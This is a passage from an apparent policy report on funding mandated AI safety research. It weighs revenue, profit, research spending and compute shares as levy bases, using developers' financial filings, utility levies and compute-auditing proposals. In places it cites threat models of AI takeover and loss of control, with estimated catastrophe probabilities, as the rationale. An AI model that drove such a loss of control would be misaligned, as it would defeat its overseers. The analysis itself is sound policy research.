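For Anthropic, which spends about 15 cents per dollar of revenue on serving customers, *k* is about 0.85. A country could then enforce a 1% duty if it provided more than about 1.2% of the developer's sales. It would need to provide about 17% to enforce a duty equivalent to 14.5% of revenue, which is roughly what 25% of compute would cost Anthropic. If chips are scarce, the developer can sell the freed capacity to someone else, so *k* is lower and the country needs to provide a larger share of sales. If the developer would have done some of the research anyway, the duty costs it less, and a country with a smaller share of sales could enforce it.

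Canada's digital services tax suggests that market size is only part of the problem. The tax took 3% of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, above a threshold, and applied to revenue from 2022 onward. The companies had not left Canada, but on 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due, President Trump broke off trade talks with the country because of the tax. Two days later, Canada announced that it would withdraw the tax, and the talks resumed.

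In the offshore oil case, US companies spent years in arbitration to win compensation from Canada. The threat over the digital tax worked within days because it came from the companies' home government. Most of the leading Western AI developers are American, so a research duty in Canada or Britain could provoke the same response. The outcome is not certain, since Britain kept its own 2% digital services tax when it reached a trade agreement with the United States in May 2025. A research duty might also be easier to defend than a tax if companies kept the money and could do the research anywhere.

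### Would a national mandate favour Chinese developers?

The worry is strongest for a large duty that the US imposed only on its own companies. In Gan's model, halving capability research delays a developer by about four months. If the US lead were shorter than that, a Chinese company could overtake it. A rule meant to make AI safer might then leave the most powerful models with developers that the US government has much less control over.

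The June restrictions give this worry some support. When Anthropic tested whether other models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, found the same ones. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable was not unusually dangerous, but if the test was right, the order took a product away from Anthropic's customers without removing the ability that had alarmed officials.

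A small duty, such as a 1% levy, would delay a developer by only a few days, while Anthropic lost its two best models for 18 days because of a single weakness in its safeguards. Slower research and lost sales are different kinds of harm, but if better safety research prevented even an occasional order of this sort, it could easily be worth a few days' delay. It might also give customers who want a supplier they can trust a reason to choose an American model.

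The US government has other ways to protect the lead. IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, partly to give the United States more time to manage the risks of automated AI research. If these controls slowed Chinese developers more than the duty slowed American ones, the United States would still gain overall. This depends on effective enforcement, and the hearings on diverted Nvidia chips give reason to doubt it. Tighter controls may also push Chinese companies to develop better chips of their own.

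China could impose a research minimum more easily than the United States could. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer many kinds of generative AI to the public, and it could add the minimum to those requirements. But it has little reason to act alone, because of the same concern about competition that American companies raise. IFP proposes that the two governments use their existing talks on AI to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways to check compliance. An agreement on equal research minimums would remove much of the concern about competition, but each government would need to believe the other's figures.

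## Is revenue a sound base for AI developers?

A research minimum needs a levy base that the government can check. Electricity companies' levies were based on revenue, which suited them because regulators already audited it, it changed slowly, and it came from one regulated activity. Governments can now check the total revenue of some AI developers almost as easily, but that revenue can multiply within a year and is a poor guide to how much AI research a company does.

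### Why revenue suited utilities

The regulator that audits Norvale, the hypothetical electricity distributor, also decides what counts as revenue, so two distributors with the same sales owe the same amount.

Norvale's revenue depends on the number of homes it serves and a price the regulator controls. If revenue grows by 3% a year, a 1% levy on last year's revenue comes to 0.97% of this year's, a difference too small to need correcting. Norvale also earns nearly all its money by delivering electricity. If it bought a hotel, the regulator would keep the hotel's income out of the tariff accounts, and so out of the levy base.

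### Sales through cloud companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell some of their AI through cloud companies, which keep a share of what the customer pays. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales. Accountants call these gross and net reporting, and the choice depends largely on which company controls the service and the relationship with the customer. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

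If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, a developer that reports gross revenue owes $1 under a 1% levy, while one that reports net revenue owes 80 cents, although each receives $80. Real contracts can widen the gap. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) puts OpenAI's share of such a sale at about 20%, so OpenAI would owe about 20 cents.

The difference is smaller for Anthropic's revenue as a whole. A person familiar with its finances told Axios that net reporting would lower the total by 6–10%. A 1% levy on its third-quarter revenue would then fall from $170 million to $153–159 million.

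The levy would also give developers a reason to rewrite their contracts so that the cloud company became the official seller. The law could prevent this by setting its own definition of revenue, either as everything customers pay for the developer's models or as the part the developer keeps. The first definition is harder to avoid, while the second is closer to what the developer can afford. Either would work if every developer had to use the same one.

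A levy on all AI revenue could also charge the same money twice. SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI and also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, for $1.25 billion a month according to SpaceX's prospectus, as cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Under a 1% levy, Anthropic would owe 1% of its customers' payments, and SpaceX would owe another 1% of the part Anthropic passed on as rent, or $150 million a year. A developer with its own data centres would pay only once. Value-added taxes avoid this problem by giving companies credit for the tax on their purchases, and a research levy could do the same.

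### AI revenue inside a larger company

SpaceX also shows that a developer's AI revenue can depend heavily on what is counted. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, breaks down the company's 2025 revenue by segment. The AI segment includes advertising on the social network X, and Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts the segment at only 6.7% of revenue when that advertising is excluded.

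| SpaceX in 2025, $ million | Revenue | 1% levy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 18,700 | 187 |
| AI segment as reported | 3,200 | 32 |
| AI segment without X's advertising | About 1,200 | About 12 |

If the largest revenue figure were the base, SpaceX would pay on revenue from its rocket launches, while with the smallest it would pay very little on a business in which it invested $12.7 billion that year.

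AI revenue is harder to measure when a company sells AI as part of another product. Suppose an office suite costs $20 a month without an AI assistant and $24 with one, and a similar assistant costs $20 on its own. The AI revenue could be the extra $4, or it could be $12, half the $24 price, because the assistant accounts for half of what the two products would cost separately. A levy on the extra charge would encourage the company to include the assistant free.

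Published figures are not enough to answer such questions. Microsoft told investors in 2026 that its AI business had passed $37 billion a year, but that total depends on what Microsoft counts as AI. OpenAI has agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed* notes that Microsoft has not shown how that commitment counts toward Azure's revenue.

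A government could avoid separating AI revenue from other revenue by charging a percentage of the whole company's revenue. Alphabet would then owe a percentage of its search advertising revenue, and a large company with a small AI laboratory would owe far more than the same laboratory would if it were independent. That might be acceptable for a rule meant to reflect ability to pay, but it would discourage large companies from starting such laboratories.

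### What stock-market filings reveal

Until Anthropic published its stock-market prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, in October 2026, outsiders relied mainly on its "run rate", which scales up recent sales to a full year. Sacra's *Anthropic* shows why the run rate would make a poor levy base. It was $9 billion at the end of 2025, but revenue for the year was $4.585 billion, so a levy on the run rate would have been almost twice as large as one on revenue at the same rate.

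The prospectus and its November amendment give revenue by quarter, total spending on compute, and the split between usage fees and subscriptions. A listed company must also publish audited accounts every year, so a government can get its total revenue without building a new audit system. The government would still have to adjust that total to fit the levy's definition.

Private developers publish much less. According to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026), OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public because the blogger Ed Zitron obtained them and the Financial Times verified them. A mandate would have to require private companies to give their accounts to the regulator.

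A regulator could partly check a developer's reported finances against other companies' filings. Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 filings that named Anthropic between January and mid-July 2026, before Anthropic had published any of its own. Most came from investment funds, but suppliers' filings revealed a good deal about what Anthropic spent on compute. They contained almost nothing about its customers. A developer's spending would therefore be easier to check this way than its revenue.

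It would also have to look at who the customers were. About 9% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue came from two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank. These may be ordinary sales, but companies with financial ties can set prices that suit them both.

### How a levy on last year's revenue lags

Many levies use last year's revenue because the figure is final and the company knows in advance what it owes. If this year's revenue is *g* times last year's and the legal rate is *t*, the levy as a share of this year's revenue is

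$$\frac{t}{g}$$

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). A 1% levy would therefore have grown 13.5-fold, from $12 million to $163 million. The table compares this with OpenAI, Norvale and an invented developer whose revenue halves.

| $ million | Revenue a year earlier | Current revenue | 1% of earlier revenue | Share of current revenue |
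|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norvale, growing by 3% | 384 | 395 | 3.8 | 0.97% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 1,200 | 16,300 | 12 | 0.07% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 3,700 | 13,070 | 37 | 0.28% |
| Developer whose revenue halves | 60,000 | 30,000 | 600 | 2.00% |

Because the levy is based on past revenue, it takes the smallest share of current revenue when a developer is growing fastest and the largest when its sales collapse. Averaging over several years, as Australia does for its contribution to grain research, would lengthen the lag. If revenue tripled every year, a levy of 1% of average revenue over the previous three years would be only 0.16% of current revenue.

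More frequent payments would help. If Anthropic had paid 1% of the previous quarter's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, it would have owed $116 million, compared with $170 million on current revenue. The law could also base payments on a forecast and correct them later, as ANEEL does with electricity tariffs. Patience reports that Anthropic had told investors to expect $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter. Actual revenue was $11.6 billion, about 6% more, so the correction would have been small.

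However, a levy that keeps up with revenue can grow faster than a company can usefully spend it. One percent of Anthropic's revenue was $46 million for all of 2025 and $332 million for the first nine months of 2026. A company would struggle to find good projects and experienced researchers for a budget seven times as large, even if it spent part of the money on chips. Brazil's electricity companies accumulated large unspent balances even though their budgets were far steadier. Basing the minimum on revenue from a few months earlier gives a developer time to plan, but a full year's lag leaves the minimum too small to matter during rapid growth.

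### Models that earn nothing

A developer can use a powerful model for its own research for months without selling access to it. However much research the model does, it brings in no direct revenue. The model may help the company build a better product, but the levy would rise only once customers paid for that product.

Suppose two developers each have $10 billion in annual revenue. One uses most of its chips to serve customers, and the other uses most of its chips to run an unreleased model that designs its successor. Both would owe $100 million under a 1% levy, although the second is doing far more of the work that worries safety researchers. A company with no product would owe nothing. In April 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at about $32 billion before it had released anything.

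Charging developers the levy as though they had bought their own model at the public price would not fix this. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 950 copies of Claude had used 210 million tokens in 21 hours while searching biological data. At $50 per million tokens, the highest price Sacra lists, an outside customer would have paid at most $10,500 for that work, and a 1% levy on that amount would have been $105. An unreleased model has no public price, so the developer would have to set one and would have an incentive to set it low.

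Revenue can also stay flat while the use of AI grows. If a developer halves its price and customers double their use, the developer owes the same levy for twice as much use. An electricity regulator would not normally face this problem, because electricity prices rarely fall so quickly.

### US universal-service contributions

The US Universal Service Fund shows what can happen when a levy applies to one category of revenue and an industry starts earning its money from other sources. The fund subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural clinics. Telecommunications companies pay for it with a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international calls and similar services. tlp.law's *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q1 Contribution Factor* (2025) explains that companies may add the charge to customers' bills, but at no more than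 the official rate.

The percentage, called the contribution factor, rises when the fund needs more money or covered revenue falls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) recalculates it every quarter. Leaving out small adjustments, the formula is

$$f = \frac{N}{0.99\,(R-N)}$$

where *N* is what the fund needs and *R* is the companies' projected revenue. The FCC subtracts *N* because revenue includes the contributions that customers pay, and takes off another 1% for bills that go unpaid. For the third quarter of 2026, the fund needed about $2.00 billion and projected revenue was $7.22 billion. With these rounded figures the formula gives 38.7%, close to the official 38.8% in the FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026).

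The rate was 17.9% in the second quarter of 2016 and 37.0% ten years later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund Contribution Base* (2026), payments from the fund stayed fairly stable, so the rate rose mainly because revenue from voice services fell. Meanwhile, the companies were earning more from services outside the levy, including broadband. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) stresses that the industry's revenue had moved to other services rather than disappeared.

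The rate then rose to 42% for the fourth quarter of 2026, and USAC, the company that administers the fund, announced a proposed rate of 48.3% for the first quarter of 2027. The gradual loss of voice revenue explains the ten-year increase better than it explains this sudden jump, which may have other causes.

If revenue fell, a research mandate with a fixed rate would provide less money for research instead of charging companies a higher rate. If the fund's needs had stayed the same, its formula would imply that covered revenue fell by about 44% between 2016 and 2026. A 1% research levy on that revenue would then have lost about 44% of its income.

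AI developers already earn money in several ways. Anthropic charges eight cents for each hour a customer's agent is active on one of its services, on top of the usual price per token, and OpenAI has tested advertising in ChatGPT. A law that covered only subscriptions and tokens would miss both. A safer law would cover all revenue from products that rely on the developer's models and let the regulator update the details.

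The regulator's power to make such updates should be clear from the start. In 2006 the FCC extended the telephone levy to internet calls, and a court upheld most of that decision the next year. The FCC's authority to charge broadband providers is less certain, and its authority to charge online content companies is weaker still. Bills before Congress would require both to contribute.

The choice of collector can also cause legal problems. The Supreme Court upheld the fund's basic financing in 2025, but in October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in *Consumers’ Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026) that Congress had never authorised the FCC to create USAC, and it cancelled the rate for the fourth quarter of 2025. A law that sent AI research money to a new fund would need to authorise the body that ran it.

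### The EU's fee on large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, pay for their own supervision. The European Commission divides its costs among them mainly by number of users. The law limits each provider's fee to 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year. A company that made a loss therefore pays nothing, and the others cover its share up to their own limits.

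Suppose supervision costs €12 million and three platforms have the same number of users. Two made profits of €40 billion each, which caps their fees at €20 million each. The third made a loss and pays nothing, so the other two pay €6 million each instead of €4 million. Meta objected that a loss-making company might have many users and need just as much supervision.

Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. The Commission had put its method of counting users in the decisions addressed to each company. The court held that the method belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and national governments can block. The profit cap was not a reason for the annulment. The court kept the fees in force for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the procedure. A research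 mandate could fail in the same way if the regulator worked out the levy base company by company without first adopting a general method.

A profit cap would defeat the purpose of a mandate for AI developers. Anthropic reported a net loss for the first half of 2026, mainly because of accounting charges on its convertible notes and similar instruments, so a levy capped by that half-year's net income would have been zero. The EU fee still works when some companies pay nothing, because others make up most or all of the difference, but if a company's duty to do its own safety research fell to zero, no other company would have to make up the shortfall.

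### Deciding which companies a law covers

AI laws and proposals already use revenue or spending thresholds to decide which companies they cover. California's SB 53 places more duties on large developers. Quartz describes the thresholds in the framework that Anthropic proposed to Congress in June 2026, and *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* sets out those proposed by the think tank Americans for Responsible Innovation.

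| Law or proposal | Computing used to train a model | Financial test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, fuller duties | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion |
| ARI's blueprint | At least 10<sup>26</sup> operations | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year |

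A company must meet both tests in its row. The financial test keeps expensive obligations away from small companies and university laboratories.

Revenue works better for deciding whether the law covers a company than for setting an amount owed. Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million whether it reports gross or net, so the law covers it either way. Under a levy, the choice between gross and net changes the bill by millions of dollars. Accurate figures matter only for companies close to a threshold, but under a levy they matter for every company that pays.

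Even a threshold can miss a company it should cover if it depends on revenue alone. A start-up that spent $2 billion on AI research and sold nothing would escape SB 53's fuller duties, though some lighter ones would apply if it trained a large enough model. It would meet the financial test in Anthropic's framework, and probably ARI's too. ARI would also apply its rules to models used only inside the company, because dangerous capabilities can appear before the public has access.

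If a law used the same $500 million threshold to impose a 1% levy on all revenue, a company that grew from $499 million to $501 million would suddenly owe $5 million. It could instead charge only the revenue above the threshold:

$$\text{levy} = t \times \max(0,\; R-500)$$

with *R* in millions of dollars. A company with $600 million of revenue would owe $1 million, and one with $16 billion would owe almost the full 1%. Brazil's oil contracts have no such adjustment.

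### Revenue, profit or research spending

OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts show how much the choice of base matters. The 2024 figures come from Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, the original report on the leaked accounts.

| $ million | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3,700 | 13,070 | 16,286 |
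| Operating profit | −8,780 | −20,920 | −693 |
| Research and development | 7,810 | 19,180 | About 9,700 |
| 1% of revenue | 37 | 131 | 163 |
| 1% of operating profit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% of research and development | 78 | 192 | About 97 |

Anthropic's research figure is less certain than the others. Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs for research, but Sacra's figures imply that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute for all purposes in that half-year. The $9.7 billion is therefore probably its entire research budget, including salaries.

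Profit is the worst of the three bases for a mandate. It reflects ability to pay, as the trigger in Brazil's oil contracts does. But a developer could lower its profit, and so its safety duty, by spending more on capability research or by paying high prices to a supplier that owns part of it. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its investor and main supplier of compute. Microsoft's prices may be fair, but a regulator would have to check them.

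A safety minimum should balance capability research, and research spending tracks that more closely than revenue does. Research spending includes work on models that the company never sells, and a minimum based on it would also apply to a start-up with no customers. If a law required 10% of research spending to go to safety, a developer that spent $9 billion on capability research would have to spend $1 billion on safety research, plus another $1 for each further $9 of capability research. If the minimum were based on revenue, the developer could double its capability research without having to spend more on safety, as long as its revenue stayed the same.

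Research spending has also grown less abruptly than revenue, at least at OpenAI, where it rose 2.5-fold in 2025 while revenue rose 3.5-fold. A 1% levy on the previous year's research spending would have come to 0.41% of 2025 research spending, still well short of 1%, while the same levy on revenue would have come to 0.28% of 2025 revenue.

Companies have considerable freedom to decide what to call research, which is the weakness of using research spending as the base. A developer could reduce its safety duty by describing work on a new model as product engineering or customer support. Research tax credits create the opposite incentive, because a company gains by counting more of its work as research. A government could require developers to report the same figure for the duty and the credit, so a developer that reported less research would also lose some of its tax credit. This would work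 less well for a company that made no taxable profit and had little immediate use for the credit.

A law could also set the minimum at 1% of revenue or 1% of research spending, whichever is larger. OpenAI would have owed $192 million for 2025, based on its research spending, and Anthropic $163 million for the first half of 2026, based on its revenue. A developer would still owe 1% of its revenue if it moved costs out of its research budget, and 1% of its research spending if it kept its best model off the market.

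## Could a share of compute replace a share of revenue?

A developer that keeps its best model for its own research earns nothing from it directly, but it still has to run the model on chips. A minimum share of compute would therefore cover work that a levy on revenue misses. A government can also find and count chips, because they are physical objects that only a few companies make. Finding out what a developer does with them is much harder, and Gan notes that developers don't yet keep the accounts an audit would need.

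### Proposals since 2023

OpenAI's 2023 pledge covered 20% of the compute it had secured by then, not 20% of its future total. The difference mattered because developers were buying chips quickly. If a developer's compute doubled every year, chips equal to 20% of the original amount would make up 10% of its total after one year and 1.25% after four.

OpenAI made the pledge when it announced a new research team called Superalignment. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get compute. Later that year OpenAI said it was keeping its promise and had always meant it to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. Critics replied that the original announcement had clearly promised the compute for the problem Superalignment was set up to solve. Outsiders could not settle the argument because OpenAI had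 not published figures on how it used its chips.

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and many co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan recounts. A research budget covers salaries and chips, but not the chips used to serve customers. In 2025 the economist Charles Jones raised the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

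Most of the 2026 proposals base the requirement on compute. AI Futures Project would eventually require developers to use 25% of their compute for safety research and at least 70% to serve outside customers, leaving about 5% for capability research. The customer minimum matters because a safety minimum alone led the three racing developers in Gan's model to shift compute from customers to capability research. AI Futures Project suggests that the government and companies start with a pilot that requires 5–20% for safety.

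*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting capability research directly. In its example, capability research falls from 64% of a developer's compute to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51% and research that does not advance capability rises from 4% to 11%. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the period of very fast, AI-driven progress by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent a takeover by AI, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

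ptd (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, makes a smaller demand in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. The duty to spend 25% of compute on safety would begin when models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. The strongest public model scored 169 when ptd made the comparison. The 25% is the midpoint of the 20–30% of capital costs that nuclear plants often spend on safety. That is a weak basis for the number, because capital costs pay for building a plant, not for research.

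### How much the base matters

A percentage means little until the law says what it is a percentage of. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and a compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If *R* is revenue and *C* is the compute expense, a levy of a fraction *t* of revenue is equivalent to this share of compute:

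$$s = t \times \frac{R}{C}$$

A 1% levy on revenue would therefore have equaled about 1.8% of Anthropic's compute. The table applies several proposed rates to the same half-year. Its last row uses Anthropic's research budget of about $9.7 billion, which probably includes salaries.

| Rule | $ million | Percentage of revenue | Percentage of compute expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of revenue | 163 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
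| 5% of compute | 447 | 2.7 | 5 |
| 20% of compute | 1,789 | 11.0 | 20 |
| 25% of compute | 2,236 | 13.7 | 25 |
| A third of the research budget | About 3,200 | About 20 | About 36 |

The largest of these duties is about 20 times the smallest. A 20% share of compute costs only 11 times as much as a 1% share of revenue, though the percentages alone might suggest 20 times.

These conversions go out of date quickly. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was $1.163 billion and its compute cost $2.334 billion, so 1% of revenue would have paid for 0.5% of its compute, and 20% of its compute would have cost 40% of revenue. A legislature that wanted safety research to receive a set share of a developer's compute would have to keep adjusting the revenue rate.

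A 1% levy on revenue might not have changed what Anthropic did. Gan reports that the company estimated about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. If that week was typical and research used at least 30% of Anthropic's compute, its safety compute was worth more than $163 million over the half-year. Research probably used well over 30%, because at least 73% of the company's compute went to research, model development, internal use and free users of Claude rather than to paying customers. If research had used all of that 73%, safety would have received about $390 million of compute. A 20% minimum would have required more than four times that amount.

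The expense line therefore covers nearly everything Anthropic does with its chips, including serving paying customers. It also covers "infrastructure", so some of the money may have paid for things other than chip time. Before the filing, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI spending, had to estimate Anthropic's costs from press reports and could not separate out staff spending.

Even a complete expense line measures money, and developers pay very different prices for the same chips. Suppose a developer rents 80 chips for $1 an hour each under long contracts and another 20 for $3 an hour each at short notice. It spends $140 an hour, so a safety minimum of 20% of spending comes to $28. That would pay for 28 of the cheap chips but only about nine of the expensive ones. A law meant to reserve a fixed share of the computing itself would have to count chip-hours.

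### How to count compute

No standard method for such a count existed in early 2025. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), the only openly available guidelines came from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large technology companies with an interest in the result. The paper's first principle is to count all the money and compute a project uses.

Dean and Larsen propose a method that covers all of a developer's chips. The developer would first log everything the chips do and sort it into research, answering customers, the company's own use of its models, and monitoring. Each entry would record the job's chip-hours, who ran it, and the type of chip used. Entries for research jobs would also identify the code and data used and any other jobs they started. For customers' questions, the log would record whether the answers later helped to train a model.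 It would omit the text of any conversation that the customer's contract forbids the developer to keep.

The developer then has to convert different chips to a common unit. The usual choice is one hour on an H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. If a developer uses *h<sub>k</sub>* hours of chip type *k*, and each of those hours is worth *w<sub>k</sub>* hours on an H100, its total is

$$E = \sum_k w_k h_k$$

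Epoch AI has used H100 equivalents to compare companies. It converted the electric power capacity OpenAI disclosed for its data centres into about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, so a 20% share would be about 340,000.

The weights are partly a matter of judgement, because a new chip may do three times as much arithmetic as an old one but move data only twice as fast. Suppose a developer uses 400 hours on old chips for safety research and 400 hours on new chips for everything else. The safety share is 33% if a new chip counts as two old ones, and 25% if it counts as three. A law would need to fix the weights in advance and apply the same ones to every company. Dean and Larsen propose that each developer publish its conversion ratios.

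After that, people and AI systems would classify each job by whether it advances capability. The developer would also estimate how much of its compute sat idle because chips were broken, held in reserve or not yet installed. In Dean and Larsen's example this is 7%. At that rate, a safety share of 18.6% of all compute is 20% of the compute in use.

The developer would publish the resulting breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of the error. It would also describe about 30 of the research projects that it had classified as not advancing capability. It would choose these at random, and a project that used ten times as much compute would be ten times as likely to appear. If a fraction *f* of this compute belongs to wrongly classified projects, the chance that at least one of them appears among 30 is

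$$1-(1-f)^{30}$$

If 10% are wrongly classified, the chance is 96%. If 2% are, it is 45% in a single report but more than 99% over half a year (13 reports). This assumes a reader can recognise the mistake from a short description, which will not always be true.

Dean and Larsen recommend publishing the breakdown in documents where false statements are punishable. They would first put it in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later move it to financial disclosures. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the numbers carefully before signing.

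Finally, an independent auditor would verify the breakdown. Dean and Larsen say the basic method is not robust enough to enforce a slowdown, because a developer facing a strict limit would be under great pressure to understate its capability research. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under such a limit, though this is an estimate for a proposed system, not a measured result. If it means six percentage points of total compute, the error is larger than a 5% safety minimum, but it would matter much less for a rule that cut capability research from 64% to 19%.

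Anthropic's own accounts show that much work remains before it can reliably measure the share of its compute used for safety research. In a stock-market filing quoted by Gan, the company says it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The 6% figure for safety research came from labels that staff applied as best they could for one week. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how it allocates compute and plans to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor such figures.

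The evaluator METR worked under similar conditions when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said the material could help its rivals. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where it had relied on removed evidence. A compute audit would face the same conflict between informing the public and protecting commercial secrets. A government could require developers to show everything to a regulator that keeps it confidential, as banks show their loan books to supervisors, but the public would then have to trust the regulator.

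### Telling safety research from capability research

A regulator that examines a utility's research has to decide whether the work is research at all. When Norvale, the hypothetical distributor, replaces a broken transformer, it is plainly trying to keep the power on, not to learn something new. Other cases are harder, such as a new billing system that a company might describe as research. But routine work and research usually differ in who does them, what they produce and where the costs appear in the accounts.

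The same engineers may do safety and capability research with the same code on the same chips, and the two differ in what the results help people do. If a team finds a way to trace a model's false answers back to the training examples that caused them, the developer can use the method to make its next model more honest or to select training data that makes the model better at programming. An auditor who reads the code and watches the experiment run may be unable to tell which use the team intended.

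FERC faced a milder version of this problem when it tried to define core gas research. Mislabeled gas research meant that the wrong customers paid, whereas mislabeled AI research could let a developer use its safety budget to speed up the progress that the budget is supposed to balance.

Dean and Larsen would count a job as capability research if it advances capability at all, even if it also improves safety. This strict definition works well for a limit on capability research, because a developer cannot get around the limit by adding a safety purpose to an ordinary experiment. It works less well for a safety minimum. Suppose a developer spends 5% of its compute on pure safety research and another 10% on projects that serve both purposes. Its safety share is 5% under the strict definition and 15% under a broad one. If it had to reach 15% under the strict definition, it might replace valuable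 mixed projects with less useful ones that plainly qualify.

AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and doubts that a regulator could separate the two, since the developer knows much more about its research than the regulator does. It would instead require the developer to publish the code and results of everything it does with its safety compute. The developer could still use that compute for capability research, but it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would get the benefit.

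The group's starting minimum of about 5% of compute is low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capability research. Developers could withhold some code, such as code revealing how a model is built, and could ask an auditor to approve other exceptions. The minimum would rise if the arrangement produced useful safety research and little capability research. Developers could also give the compute to outside safety organisations.

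Publication discourages a developer from using its safety compute for capability research, but gives it little reason to do good safety research. The developer must use the compute for safety either way, so it may choose projects that improve its reputation or are easy to run. AI Futures Project points out that if the rules require too much disclosure, a developer may keep its newest methods out of its safety experiments to prevent leaks, and the results may then not apply to its newest models. As an alternative, it suggests that auditors could check that the work is safety research and estimate how much capability the developer gained from it. The required share would then rise or fall with that estimate.

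Published work also offers outsiders a rough way to compare companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected the titles of developers' papers and blog posts and used a Google model to estimate whether each was about safety. It warns against comparing Google DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because a list of papers is not equivalent to a selection of posts on a company's website. The analysis also counts small and huge experiments equally and misses any work a developer keeps secret, so it cannot replace a record of compute.

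### Who should give up the compute?

Gan models a single developer and compares taking the extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. The developer starts with 50% of its compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Gan assumed this split, although the 5% is close to Anthropic's estimate for one week.

As in Gan's model of three developers, the period of rapid progress lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which here means losing control of AI. Gan takes both figures from an example by AI Futures Project. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. At a safety share of *s*, the rate of learning compared with the original 5% is

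$$y(s) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

Half of the learning needs no special compute, because the developer learns from watching models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so a developer that quadruples its share from 5% to 20% learns only 50% faster overall. Each month of learning lowers all later danger by about 8% at the original 5% share and by about 11% at a 14.8% share.

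Gan then lets a regulator change the split, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months. In the model, this value also grows with the square root of compute. If all the compute moved to safety comes from customers, their share can fall from 45% to 35.2%, which raises the safety share to 14.8%.

| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
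|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% |
| Customers give up compute | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Capability research gives up compute | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |
| Customers give up compute, mostly early on | 50% | More than a third at first, later 5% | The rest | 51.0% |

Moving compute from customers to safety research reduces their service but doesn't delay better models. Taking the compute from capability research instead delays better models by up to 1.2 months in the table. Safety researchers then have longer to prepare for each new level of capability, so each unit of compute they receive reduces danger by about 25% more than a unit taken from customers. But customers also wait longer for the end of the period, when capability research stops and frees its chips.

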